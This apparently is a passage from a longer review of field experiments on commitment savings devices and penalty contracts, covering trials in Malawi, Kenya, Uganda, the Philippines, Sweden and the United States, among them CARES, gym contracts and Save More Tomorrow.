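Tobacco farmers in Malawi earn most of their cash at harvest and need it months later for seed and fertiliser. *Facilitating Savings for Agriculture* (Brune, Giné and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that dealt with the deposit problem by paying farmers for their crops straight into a bank account instead of in cash. Some farmers could open only an ordinary account, while others could also lock up part of the money until a date they chose.

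The 21% take-up that J-PAL reports counts farmers who signed up for the locked account. *When Commitment Fails*, John's study of another Philippine trial, lists 5.5% for the same account, which seems to be the unrounded version of the 6% who used it.

The farmers with accounts saved more before planting, used more fertiliser and other inputs, and earned more from the next harvest. The increase in savings was only a small fraction of the increase in spending on inputs, so money kept safe in the accounts cannot have paid for most of it. Brune and colleagues conclude that something other than self-control must have contributed to these gains.

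An earlier version of the study, from 2011, reported significant gains only among farmers who were also offered the locked account, and its evidence suggested that they benefited by keeping money from relatives and neighbours. So few farmers used the lock that the locked money is very unlikely to explain the gains. Having any bank account may have given farmers an excuse to refuse requests, whether or not the money was locked.

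### Looser devices in Kenya and Uganda

If family pressure and the lack of a safe place keep people from saving, they may not need an account that locks their money away. Dupas and Robinson (2013) examined this in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* by giving different savings devices to members of savings groups in western Kenya. Members pay into a common pot at each meeting and take turns receiving it. The trial covered 113 groups and 771 people, according to J-PAL's *Constraints to Saving for Health Expenditures in Kenya*.

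Some members received a "safe box", a lockable metal box, and kept the key themselves. Others received an almost identical "lockbox", but a charity worker kept the key and the money was for preventive health care, such as mosquito nets. A third device was an extra group pot for preventive care, and a fourth was an individual account, run by the group, for health emergencies only.

More members used the safe box (74%) than the more restrictive lockbox (65%). Simply having a safe place to keep money raised health savings by 66%. Reserving the money for a particular purpose helped only if that purpose was emergencies or if the saver's friends and relatives often asked for money. Other savers got no clear benefit from handing over the key to money meant for preventive care.

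J-PAL attributes the lower use of the lockbox to people's need to cover unexpected expenses. A member with a sick child could not spend the money she had locked away for a mosquito net on treatment. The emergency account also restricted spending, but it let her use the money for treatment. Some people still wanted the stricter arrangement, and about 12% of the members offered a lockbox asked whether the charity worker could keep holding the key after the programme ended.

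These devices also seem to have lasted better than SEED. According to a Center for Global Development table of savings studies, 39% of participants were still using theirs three years later. That figure combines strict and loose devices, so it doesn't show which kind lasted. Convenience may have helped, since a box at home needs no renewal and no trip to a branch. The group pot raised spending on preventive care the most, more than doubling it. Its members faced one another at every meeting, which put pressure on them that a box doesn't.

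The Ugandan school accounts come closer to isolating the effect of strictness. In *Loose Knots*, Karlan and Linden (2014) studied a programme in which staff collected pupils' savings at primary schools every week and returned them at the end of term. Pupils in some schools received cash, which they were supposed to spend on school supplies, while pupils in others received vouchers that bought only school supplies. Both versions held the money for the same time, so they differed in what pupils could spend it on afterwards.

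Pupils saved more when they expected to receive their savings in cash rather than vouchers. Where the programme also involved parents, the cash version increased spending on school supplies and raised test scores by 0.14 standard deviations. The voucher version had no detectable effect on either. The looser commitment did more for education because pupils saved less when their savings were reserved for it. The savers were children, though, and their parents had some influence over the money, so the result may not apply to adults with their own accounts.

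### Saving in place of temptation

A lock on withdrawals controls when people can spend their money, but not what they buy. In *Randomization for Causality, Ethnography for Mechanisms*, Godoy, Karlan and Zinman (2021) found that promoting savings lockboxes in a largely self-sufficient society led people to drink more alcohol. They call the result surprising because access to financial services usually reduces spending on temptations or leaves it unchanged. But someone who struggles to save for a large purchase of alcohol has the same savings problem as someone who struggles to save for a roof.

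Researchers in Kenya have been testing whether saving can displace drinking and paying for sex. The first trial, reported in *Effect of a Prize-Linked Savings Intervention on Savings and Healthy Behaviors*, used prizes rather than locked accounts. Over nine weeks, it compared an account offering the chance of a prize with one paying standard interest. Men used the prize account more but did not save significantly more or spend significantly less on alcohol, gambling and transactional sex. Savings did rise among the nearly 70% of men who started with nothing in the bank. Many participants said they needed more training in making deposits by phone, so practical difficulties may have hidden a larger effect.

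A longer trial, Akiba (Swahili for "savings"), followed. *A savings intervention to reduce men's engagement in HIV risk behaviors* (Egbe, Omollo and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to enrol 1,500 men aged 18 to 39 who drank and had recently paid for sex. Half would receive help with a bank account, an opening deposit of 500 shillings (about $4), text reminders of their savings goals, and a monthly chance to win about 500 to 10,000 shillings, depending on how much their balance had grown. The other half would receive basic health education and advice on saving. The main outcome is whether a man catches HIV or another sexually transmitted infection within two years. *Statistical Analysis Plan (The Akiba Trial)* (Bair, Putt and colleagues, 2025) adds separate measures of spending on alcohol, gambling and sex, which would show whether new savings came out of that spending.

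*Crowding Out Temptation* (Thirumurthy, Bair and colleagues, 2026) presents experimental evidence on savings and health behaviour in Kenya. Its researchers and subject overlap with those of the Akiba trial, which suggests that the evidence comes from that trial. If so, it is about encouraging people to save rather than binding them, because the trial's protocol describes no restriction on withdrawals. The savings goals are at most a soft commitment, and the men receive them together with prizes, reminders and a free deposit, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the goals from the effects of the rest.

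### When a tighter lock helps

The Kenyan and Ugandan trials suggest that strictness puts people off, but an experiment in the United States found the opposite. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, had 1,045 adults divide a sum of money between two accounts. One allowed withdrawals at any time. The other was randomly assigned to charge 10% for early withdrawals, charge 20%, or prohibit them. When both accounts paid the same interest, the account that prohibited early withdrawals attracted the most money.

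We would expect this if some participants foresaw their own present bias. A 10% charge may not stop someone who badly wants to spend, so a person who knows this about herself will put more of her money in an account that doesn't allow early withdrawals. She also has less need to worry about emergencies, because she can keep a reserve in the other account.

When the restricted account paid higher interest, strictness no longer made much difference to deposits, probably because the extra interest attracted savers who see no self-control problem in themselves. Suppose the restricted account pays $1 a year more on every $100, and early withdrawal costs $10. Such a saver will use it as long as she thinks the chance of having to withdraw early is below 1 in 11. If the charge rises to $20, that chance must be below 1 in 21, so fewer of these savers will deposit. At equal interest, they have no reason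 to use the restricted account. At higher interest, stricter terms deter them but attract sophisticated savers, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

Banks and governments often pay savers extra for locking money away, and this result suggests that the extra payment makes it harder to tell who wants the lock itself. SEED paid no extra interest, which is one reason its take-up is better evidence of demand for the lock than take-up of a higher-interest account.

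The American experiment also differs from the African trials in ways that could explain the conflict. Its participants divided money the researchers provided, and people accept restrictions on such money more readily than on their own. They made the decision once, whereas the Kenyan savers had to decide again each time they made a deposit. The American accounts restricted only when people could withdraw, while the lockbox and the school vouchers also restricted what the money could buy. This last difference can't be the whole explanation, because J-PAL reports that Kenyan parents were less likely to open a mobile account with a date lock than an ordinary one.

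A tighter lock therefore looks most useful for a lump sum that a person can set aside all at once while keeping a reserve elsewhere. It is most likely to deter poor savers who have to make deposits from their daily earnings and may need the money back at short notice. This is an inference rather than a tested result, because the trials differ in many other ways. The closest to a direct test is the comparison within the Kenyan trial, where reserving money for emergencies helped but reserving it for prevention did little for most people.

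The number of people who open a locked account is a poor guide to how many will use it. When another Philippine bank offered a copy of SEED, 42% of clients opened an account, compared with 28% for the original. But only 21% of those who opened the copy went on to deposit money, compared with half for the original. As a result, about 9% of clients offered the copy used it, compared with 14% for SEED.

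## Contracts with a penalty for failing

Unlike a locked account, a penalty contract can push a saver to keep making deposits, because she loses money if she misses a target she set. That loss can also leave her worse off than if she had not signed the contract.

### How large the penalty has to be

The earlier saver with β = 0.5 skips the deposit because, on the day, giving up 6 units of well-being now for 10 later looks worth −1 to her. A penalty that she feels the same day changes her mind only if it is above 1 unit. If she won't feel the loss until later, the penalty has to be above 2 units, because she counts all future gains and losses at half their value.

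If she knows her own β, she will choose a same-day penalty just above 1, make the deposit and come out 4 ahead. A much higher penalty would hurt her in a bad week, when a medical bill raises the sacrifice from 6 to 20 and she does better to skip the deposit and pay the penalty. Skipping leaves her about 1 worse off, whereas a forced deposit would leave her 10 worse off. The penalty contract is therefore worth accepting if the chance of a bad week is below 4/5, while forced deposits are worth accepting only if it is below 2/7.

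Now suppose she is partially naive and believes her β will be 0.58. She expects depositing to feel like −6 + 5.8 = −0.2 on the day, so a penalty of 0.5 seems ample. When the day comes, depositing feels like −1 and paying the penalty feels like −0.5, so she pays. She loses 0.5 and makes no deposit, whereas without the contract she would have ended at 0. A fully naive saver with the same bias sees no need for a contract and ends at 0, so in this case the partially naive saver is worse off than the fully naive one.

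A smaller misjudgement doesn't necessarily help. A saver who believes her β will be 0.51 is almost exactly right, but if she chooses the smallest penalty she thinks will work, about 0.9, she defaults and loses more than the saver who chose a penalty of 0.5. In John's formal model, any naivety at all turns the gain from a contract into a loss. She cites a theoretical paper by Heidhues and Kőszegi, *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (2009), which found that commitment is likely to harm partially sophisticated people. The sudden change from gain to loss depends on people choosing the smallest penalty they think will hold them. Someone who adds a safety margin avoids the loss if the margin covers her mistake. In this example, every 0.01 by which she overestimates her β lowers the penalty she thinks she needs by 0.1.

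The model also predicts that, among people who are equally biased and know they can't save unaided, those who understand their bias better are less likely to sign up. A saver with a β of 0.1 needs a penalty above 5, and a contract that severe isn't worth having once the chance of a bad week passes 4/9. If she wrongly believes her β is 0.5, she expects a penalty of 1 to be enough, so she signs up and fails.

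### An instalment account in the Philippines

John tested a contract of this kind with 1st Valley Bank, a small rural bank in Mindanao. Interviewers went door to door in low- and middle-income areas near two branches and enrolled 913 people who had a large expense coming up, 94% of them women. A week later, marketers offered each person a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos ($2.40) and helped them write a savings plan. The plan named a goal, a date three to six months away and equal weekly or fortnightly instalments.

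John offered a quarter of the sample no account to go with their savings plan. She offered another quarter a copy of the locked SEED account, and 42% accepted. The remaining half were offered an account that made the instalments binding. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, charged a termination fee and returned the rest. The client chose the fee when she signed, with a minimum of 150 pesos for goals below 2,500 pesos and 250 for larger ones. The bank gave the fees to charity because many people distrusted banks and might have thought a fee the bank kept was a trick. The opening deposit had to be at least as large as the minimum fee, so the bank always held enough to collect that minimum.

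Marketers reached 423 people with this offer, and 159 signed. When the marketers came back a week later to collect the opening deposit, 45 of the signers didn't pay. That left 114 clients, or 27% of those offered the account.

By their goal dates, about 130 days later on average, people in the control group had saved 27 pesos at the bank. The offer of a locked account added 148 pesos, and the offer of the instalment account added 429 after subtracting penalties (about $10, or a fifth of a typical household's weekly income). Both offers also raised the share of people who had bought what they were saving for by 12 to 13 percentage points, from a base of 41%. But people offered the locked account were also 12 points more likely to have borrowed for the purchase, so loans may explain most of their extra purchases. The instalment account had no clear effect on borrowing.

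These averages combine two groups. Fifty-one clients (45%) made every payment and reached goals of 950 to 7,150 pesos. The other 63 (55%) defaulted, and 35 of them paid nothing after the opening deposit. Only 10 of the defaulters got past the fifth instalment. Penalties totalled 11,370 pesos and averaged 180 pesos per defaulter, roughly a day's wage. Thirty-one clients lost everything they had put in, and another nine lost more than half.

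Eighty percent of all the clients had chosen the lowest fee the bank allowed for their goal. This fits the example of the saver who thinks a small penalty will be enough, but a fully sophisticated person would also choose the minimum if it was enough for her.

### Bad luck or bad judgement

Defaulting isn't always a mistake, since a client could sensibly sign, lose her income to an illness and pay the fee. John's main argument against emergencies as the explanation is that 31% of clients dropped out straight after the opening deposit and few did later. If emergencies struck at random, about the same share of the remaining clients should have dropped out each week.

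A survey at the end of the trial asked about 17 kinds of emergency, from sickness to flood damage. The answers imply that about 2.8% of people faced a new emergency each week. At that rate, around 37% of clients would face at least one during a typical plan of 16 weekly instalments. If every emergency caused a default, emergencies could explain many of the defaults overall, but only about one in eleven of those that came immediately after clients opened an account.

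The observed pattern is unlikely to have arisen because some people had far more emergencies than others and dropped out first. Many clients would have had to have emergencies more often than once every three weeks, but no client reported more than about one every eight weeks. Clients who expected frequent trouble should also have avoided the contract, but people with more emergencies in the previous year were about as likely to sign up as anyone else. When a tropical storm reached the region in December 2012, 41 of the 63 accounts were already in default.

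So most of the early defaulters probably misjudged something, though it is harder to say what. They may have overestimated their patience or underestimated the trouble of getting 150 pesos a week out of the household budget. Among those who opened an account, women with less say in household decisions defaulted more often, which suggests they hadn't foreseen family disagreements. Branch and Mosenkis, in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, an article for the research organisation that helped run the trial, write that nothing predicted default, but John found several predictors. Distance from the bank made no clear difference, and defaulters had not overestimated their future income significantly more than successful clients had.

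To test whether poor self-knowledge was to blame, John needed a measure of sophistication that didn't rely on demand for commitment. She first asked people to choose between 200 pesos and a different, usually larger, sum a month later. Some choices offered the 200 pesos that day and others offered it in a month. She classified people as present-biased if they demanded more for waiting when the wait began immediately, and 17% did. She then asked everyone to imagine winning ten certificates for nights out at a restaurant, valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. She counted present-biased people as sophisticated if they reported a large gap between the two numbers and as naive if the gap was small.

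The results fit the model. Present bias alone did not predict who opened an account, but among present-biased people, each extra certificate of reported temptation lowered take-up by six or seven percentage points. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. Those who reported more temptation chose higher penalties when they signed up.

This evidence is only suggestive because it rests on few people. John classified about 14 of the 63 defaulters as present-biased from their answers to the survey questions, but could easily have missed others. More than a third of the sample took the earlier money every time, so their answers could not show a change of mind. The temptation score was also unrelated to present bias across the sample, though people aware of their bias might be expected to report more temptation.

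When the bank invited clients to order the account again, about two-thirds of the successful ones did, compared with 29% of the defaulters. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were especially unlikely to reorder. Many clients seem to have learned only by paying the penalty that the contract didn't suit them.

### Smokers who stake their own money

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports the trial of CARES, the Philippine account that smokers forfeit if they fail a nicotine test after six months. Bank staff approached people in the street and enrolled 2,000 smokers in the trial. Of the 781 they offered an account, 83 (11%) accepted. Almost all of these were in the group that the bank also offered weekly visits to collect deposits. Among smokers not offered the visits, 4% accepted.

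Of the 83, 29 passed the test and 54 (65%) failed. (Giné and colleagues report a 66% failure rate because they also count two smokers who asked for an account without being offered one.) At the start, 74% of those who accepted had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. The contract therefore attracted people who were confident they would quit, but most of them failed the test.

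The way the stake grew may have contributed to this. Clients could open an account with 50 pesos ($1), and everyone who went on to fail opened with that amount. The penalty then rose only if the client chose to deposit more. Those who passed built up an average of 1,080 pesos, while those who failed had 277 at stake, and only about one in ten of those who failed was still depositing by the halfway point. A smoker who is slipping has good reason to stop adding to a fund she expects to lose, so the penalty stayed smallest for the people who needed it most. Giné and colleagues point out that the smaller stakes also limited how much these clients lost.

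The offer still seems to have increased quitting. A year after it, and six months after the money had gone back to the client or to charity, staff gave everyone they could find a surprise test. Counting anyone who didn't take the test as a smoker, the pass rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among people offered CARES than in the control group, where about 9% passed. That is a large relative gain for such a low take-up rate. Only 21 account holders passed, or 2.7% of everyone offered an account, so they can hardly explain the whole effect even if none of them would have quit otherwise. Chance could explain the rest, since the estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points. Giné and colleagues also suggest that hearing about CARES may have made quitting seem more achievable to people who turned it down.

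Three account holders who had passed the six-month test gave longer interviews in 2009. Two said they would have stopped smoking eventually anyway. The third worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. Fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking, but she relapsed after the programme ended.

A larger American trial compared deposits with plain rewards. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) assigned 2,538 people, all employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends, to usual care or one of four incentive programmes. Two programmes paid rewards worth about $800 for quitting, one to individuals and one to groups. The other two required a $150 deposit, which participants got back, plus about $650, if they quit.

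| | Rewards | Deposits | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the programme | 90.0% | 13.7% | – |
| Stopped smoking for six months, of everyone assigned | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Stopped smoking for six months, of those who accepted | 17.1% | 52.3% | – |

The deposit programmes' threefold advantage among those who accepted them may partly reflect motivation, since people willing to risk $150 were presumably keener to quit in the first place. Halpern and colleagues therefore estimated the results for the roughly 14% of smokers who would accept either programme. In this group, deposits raised the quit rate by 13 points more than rewards did, with a margin of error from 3 to 23. The estimate assumes that these smokers' underlying odds of quitting were about nine times those of smokers who would accept only rewards. If the true ratio were 23, the advantage would fall to about 6 points and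 might be zero.

Deposits seem to work better for the people who make them, while rewards help more people overall. Six months after the payments ended, tests confirmed abstinence in only about half of those who had quit, and only the reward programmes still had better results than usual care. The deposits also came with a large reward, so the 52% follow-through is weak evidence of what a penalty alone could achieve. Even with that reward, surprisingly few smokers agreed to make a deposit.

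### Contracts to keep going to the gym

One way to combine the two approaches is to pay people first and offer a contract when the payments stop. *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) tested this at a large American company. Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)* describes a sample of about 1,000 headquarters staff, half of whom received free gym membership and $10 for each visit. The payments lasted four weeks and doubled gym use. Half of the paid group could then stake their own money on a promise not to go 14 days without a visit.

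About 12% accepted a contract, staking $58 on average, and 63% of those kept the promise, which required only one visit a fortnight. Payments alone had only a small lasting effect. Royer and colleagues found that adding the offer of a contract produced larger long-run changes, some still detectable several years later. A month of regular visits may have helped by giving people a realistic idea of what they could keep up, though the trial didn't test this separately.

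In that trial, people offered a contract were also offered the chance to risk money, so it can't show whether the money mattered. *Put a bet on it* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2024) tested contracts with and without a deposit in an experiment with 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym. One group received no offer. A second could sign a soft contract, setting a goal for monthly visits for one to four months. A third could sign the same contract and add a deposit, which they would lose if they missed the goal. Gym visits were 8% higher in the second group than in the first and 21% higher in the third.

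*Put a bet on it*, a Lund University article by Devon Spika on the same experiment, reports that more than 82% of people in both contract groups signed. Only 41% of those who could add money did so, depositing between 10 and 1,000 kronor. If the option to add money changed nothing for the others, the 13-point difference between the two groups came entirely from the people who deposited money. They would then each have made, on average, extra visits equal to at least 30% of the control group's average.

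Most people committed themselves to 8 to 12 visits a month for four months. The chance of meeting the goal was about 20% in the group that could add money and about five points lower in the group that could not. Members with low self-control were more likely to sign. The contracts had the largest effect on people who had been going least, and that effect continued after the contracts ended. These results are more encouraging than those of the American gym study by Carrera and colleagues, in which demand for a contract had little to do with need. This may be because the Swedish members chose their own targets and stakes, while the Americans had to accept or refuse a fixed offer.

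### Why one contract rarely failed

John also compared take-up and follow-through across earlier studies of commitment. The table gives her figures for contracts in which failure cost money. The last column is the product of the two rates, which is the share of people offered a contract who both accepted and kept it.

| Contract | Cost of failing | Take-up | Follow-through | Accepted and kept it |
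|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the Philippines: pass a nicotine test | Savings in the account | 11% | 34% | 4% |
| Patients in India: attend a prepaid check-up | The prepaid fee | 14% | 34% | 5% |
| US office workers: visit the gym every 14 days | $58 on average | 12% | 63% | 8% |
| Savers in the Philippines: pay every instalment | 150–300 pesos | 27% | 45% | 12% |
| US taxpayers: put a tax refund in a locked account | $75 | 37% | 43% | 16% |
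| Drinkers in India: pass a breath or blood alcohol test | Payment for that day | 49% | 63% | 31% |
| Data-entry workers in India: meet a daily target | Half the day's pay | 36% | 97% | 35% |

John also lists commercial bets on weight loss, which only 20% of customers won. Branch and Mosenkis conclude from her review that more than half of signers typically fail. That is true of most of these contracts, but there are large exceptions.

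The data-entry workers studied by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan are the clearest exception. Each could choose a daily output target, and she earned only half the usual rate per unit if she missed it. She got nothing extra for meeting it, so the only reason to choose a target was to make herself work. Workers who chose a target met it 97% of the time.

One reason is that the workers did not set the penalty. In the deposit example, a fixed penalty of 3 makes anyone with a β above 0.3 deposit, whatever she believes about herself, and she cannot choose a penalty that is too small. But a fixed penalty has to be large enough. If the saver needs a penalty of more than 1, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 only makes her failure more expensive. John's bank set a minimum fee, but for most clients who paid only that minimum, the penalty could still have been too small.

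A large penalty is risky when a bad day can make someone miss the target, so the workers chose low targets. Branch and Mosenkis think the workers used the contracts to hold themselves to a basic standard and avoid going home early, rather than to achieve more than usual. The data-entry workers only had to avoid doing worse than on a normal day, while smokers who sign up for CARES have to stop doing something they do every day.

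The workers also had far more practice. They learned the result of their choice each evening and could choose again, whereas a CARES client got one result after six months. The workers' demand for contracts came to match their time inconsistency only gradually, perhaps because they learned through practice. Clients in the instalment trial also made more suitable choices the second time, but the first attempt had cost the defaulters a day's wage.

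High follow-through can also mean that a contract demanded little. If a worker chose a target she would nearly always have reached anyway, her success doesn't show that the contract changed much.

### What people gain when they miss

People who miss their target can still benefit from a contract. In Stockholm, about four in five people offered a hard contract did not meet a goal under it, yet visits in that group rose by a fifth. Some CARES clients who failed said they had spent less on cigarettes, and seven of the 54 who failed at six months passed the surprise test at twelve months. Giné and colleagues cite public health research showing that even a failed attempt to quit makes eventual quitting more likely. A smoker who knows this could reasonably accept a contract she expects to fail.

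The results for the instalment account are less reassuring. It is hard to see how the 31 clients who lost their whole balance benefited, except perhaps by learning something about themselves. The 23 defaulters who kept at least half of their balance may have saved more than they would have without the account. John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have covered everyone's penalties for 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average goal. The total gains may therefore have exceeded the losses, but the successful clients didn't compensate those who lost money.

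People who fail may even end up doing worse than before they started. *Less carrot more stick* (de Buisonjé, 2024) analysed 72,974 challenges on StepBet, an app whose users typically staked $40 on meeting step goals for six weeks. Users succeeded in 73% of the challenges. Winners walked 44% more than before the challenge, while losers walked 5% less. The study had no control group, and some of the fall could be measurement error, because people who had already lost may have stopped carrying their phones. De Buisonjé still takes the possibility of a setback seriously.

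Much of this harm comes from making the penalty all or nothing. A CARES client who cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to two lost as much of her balance as one who hadn't cut down at all. John suggests that penalties that grow with each slip would be safer for partially naive people. Such people would still tend to choose too low a rate, but even a low rate would move them some way towards their goal, whereas a pass-or-fail penalty that is too small only takes their money.

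## Save More Tomorrow and automatic increases in saving

Save More Tomorrow, a programme for American workplace pensions, lets employees leave whenever they like and, unlike a penalty contract, takes no money from those who fail to follow through. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed it for employees who want to save more but never get round to it. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a 2001 survey at a large employer in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so.

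### How the programme works

*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi 2001, first draft) describes a plan in which the employer asks workers, well before their next pay rise, to agree to save more once it comes. The higher contribution starts with the first pay packet after the rise and goes up again with each later rise until it reaches a preset maximum. Workers can leave the plan at any time.

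Asking people in advance gets around present bias. The saver in the earlier example values a deposit at −1 on the day she makes it and at +2 beforehand, so she refuses to save more today but agrees to save more in three months.

Tying the increases in saving to pay rises deals with loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. At the first company to try the programme, hourly workers got rises averaging 3.25% and saved an extra 3% of pay each time. Leaving tax aside, someone who earns $100 and saves 3.5% takes home $96.50. After the rise she earns $103.25, saves 6.5% and takes home $96.54. Inflation may reduce what that money buys, but people mind this less than a visible cut. Thaler and Benartzi cite a survey in which 62% of people thought a 7% pay cut without inflation was unfair, while 22% objected to a 5% rise with 12% inflation, which leaves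 workers about equally worse off.

Once workers enrol, the programme relies on inertia, since a worker who does nothing keeps saving more. "Let's build inertia into the plan and make it work for us," Thaler says in *Save More Tomorrow*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where he taught.

### A commitment only in a weak sense

Save More Tomorrow barely fits the definition of a commitment device, because it doesn't remove any of the worker's options or penalise her for using them. At most, she has made a soft commitment to a plan, which she can leave with a little effort and without anyone else's permission.

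That effort can be enough to keep people saving. When the first increase arrives, the saver in the example would like to skip it and start again next month, because depositing now feels like a loss of 1 while each later deposit still looks worth +2. If changing her saving rate takes more than 1 unit of effort, she won't bother, and next month she will be in the same position. If she could pause with one click, she would do so every month, and the agreement wouldn't increase her saving.

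Workers can leave Save More Tomorrow without penalty, so we can infer little from their joining about whether they foresee their own weakness. A sophisticated worker may join because she knows that inertia will keep her saving, while a fully naive one may join because she expects to save more next year anyway and is glad to have someone else do the paperwork. Thaler and Benartzi expected the option to leave to make people more comfortable about joining.

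### The first company

A medium-sized manufacturing company introduced the programme in 1998. It wanted its lower-paid workers to save more, partly because American anti-discrimination rules limited executives' pension contributions when other staff saved too little. The company hired an investment consultant and offered a meeting with the consultant to all 315 employees eligible for its pension plan, and 286 accepted.

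The consultant used software to work out how much each person should save, but limited the increase to 5% of pay for anyone who seemed reluctant. Even so, only 79 people agreed to raise their saving straight away. He offered the other 207 Save More Tomorrow, which would raise their saving by 3% of pay at each annual pay rise, starting about three months later, and 162 (78%) joined.

Of the 162 participants, four dropped out of the programme before the second pay rise and another 29 between the second and the third, leaving 129, or 80%. The published version, Thaler and Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), reports that 80% stayed through the fourth rise, so almost nobody can have left between the third and the fourth.

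Average saving among those who joined went from 3.5% of pay to 6.5% after the first pay rise, 9.4% after the second, 11.6% after the third and 13.6% after the fourth, 40 months after the start. The 79 people who had followed the consultant's advice at once went from 4.4% to 9.1%, then fell to 8.7% by the third rise. Workers who had refused to save more immediately ended up saving more than those who had agreed. Those who dropped out of Save More Tomorrow stopped further increases but kept the saving rate they had reached.

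About 62% of the workers offered the programme both joined and stayed in. The highest equivalent figure among the penalty contracts that John compared was 35%. But joining was voluntary, and the 162 who joined had talked to an adviser about their finances and turned down an immediate increase in saving before agreeing to a later one. They were only about half of those eligible for the pension plan.

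The company did not assign anyone to the programme at random, so there is no proper control group. These workers were very unlikely to have nearly quadrupled their saving on their own so soon after refusing an increase, but some would probably have saved a little more as they got older and better paid. The saving rates also cover only people who stayed with the company throughout, which matters a great deal in the later evidence. Because the company introduced all parts of the programme together, its results cannot show how much of the success came from the delay, the link to pay rises or inertia. *Save More Later* (2017) points out that nobody had explicitly tested the benefit of choosing in advance in retirement saving.

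### From a choice to a default

Later employers wanted a cheaper method than using a consultant, so they advertised the programme with letters, cafeteria posters and the occasional lottery. Most set the increases at 2% of pay. Chicago Booth quotes Thaler as saying that fewer people join when they have to post a form themselves than when somebody sits down with them and fills it in.

Employers could avoid the form by making the increases automatic. Many already used automatic enrolment, in which the employer signs workers up for the pension plan unless they opt out. At one company, this had raised participation among new staff from 49% to 86%. But most of the new savers stayed at the default rate of 3% of pay, including many who would have chosen a higher rate themselves. Automatic escalation could increase their saving by raising the rate on set dates unless they opted out. The increases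 usually come once a year and need not coincide with a pay rise. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged American employers to adopt both features, as *Public Policy and Saving for Retirement* describes.

In 2013, Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported that about 25% of workers accepted automatic increases in saving when they had to ask for them, and about 85% did when the increases were the default. Most of the data ended in 2005, and most of the plans had scheduled their first increase for 2006. The researchers could therefore see who had opted out in advance, but not who would opt out when an increase was about to reduce their pay. They acknowledged this and noted that only 9% had opted out in the one plan where an increase had already happened.

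Acceptance also means something different when escalation is the default, because the employer has made the decision and the worker has not reversed it. Some of these workers want to save more and are pleased that it happens without effort, while others may not have noticed the increases.

### Nine natural experiments

*Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of what happens next. It covers nine American companies that changed their 401(k) plans, the standard workplace retirement accounts, between 2005 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrolment, two added default escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both together. Escalation raised saving by 1% of pay a year, up to a ceiling of between 6% and 15% of pay depending on the company.

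Each company applied its new rules only to people hired from a certain date. Choi and colleagues could therefore compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it. At each company, only the later group had the new default, and the pension terms were usually otherwise the same. The researchers followed both groups for up to five years.

They estimated how much money stayed in the retirement system after a worker left her job. For each worker, they added her own contributions to the employer contributions she kept, assumed a 5% annual return, and subtracted the amount that people with similar balances typically cashed out on leaving. They then calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same final sum. For example, someone who saves 6% of her pay for two years, gets nothing from her employer and cashes out 42% of the balance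 when she leaves has a constant rate of about 3.5%. Averaging these rates gives a policy's long-run effect, assuming that people behave the same way in every later job and that every later employer has the same rules.

The table compares the results with a simpler estimate, which extrapolates from people's first year, ignores withdrawals and assumes that 85% accept escalation. All figures are increases in saving as a percentage of income.

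| New policy | Companies | Simple estimate | Full estimate | Full estimate, adjusted for differences between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Default escalation added to enrolment | 2 | about 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the adjustments, the average effect across the nine companies is 77% smaller than under the simple method. The 0.2% estimate for escalation is the least certain, because it comes from only two companies and depends heavily on the adjustment. At one of them, the people hired after the change were better paid than those hired before it, so they would probably have saved more anyway. The estimate was 0.3% in an earlier version of the study, according to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024). Results from the three companies that introduced both policies also suggest that escalation had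 a small effect, since their average gain was only slightly larger than the gain from enrolment alone.

### Why the effect shrinks

Part of the gain disappears because people without automatic enrolment catch up. At two of the companies, workers who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, until the gap closed. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019) found the same in a much larger set of American plans. Within three years, the typical worker who had not been enrolled automatically had contributed as much in total as the typical worker who had. The final version (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from more than 100 plans and confirms that the gains at 12 months are much smaller by 36 months.

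Average contributions rose about as fast among people hired before automatic increases were introduced as among those hired afterwards. Choi and colleagues infer that most of those who accepted the increases would have raised their saving at a similar pace without them. Workers are also less passive than the usual account of defaults implies. At the companies with automatic enrolment but no automatic increases, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

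Many workers refuse the increases. In a sample of 21 plans that raised saving rates by default, 43% of workers accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These figures count anyone whose rate rose by one percentage point on the scheduled date, including people who had refused an earlier increase. If none of them would otherwise have saved more, the three increases would raise average saving by about 1.1% of pay, compared with about 2.6% if 85% accepted each time.

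The acceptance figures probably slightly understate workers' willingness to save more, because those already saving at the plan's ceiling cannot accept an increase and are counted as refusing. At one company, 17% of all workers accepted the first increase, but 43% of those below the ceiling did. At another, the acceptance rate was about 30% with or without workers at the ceiling.

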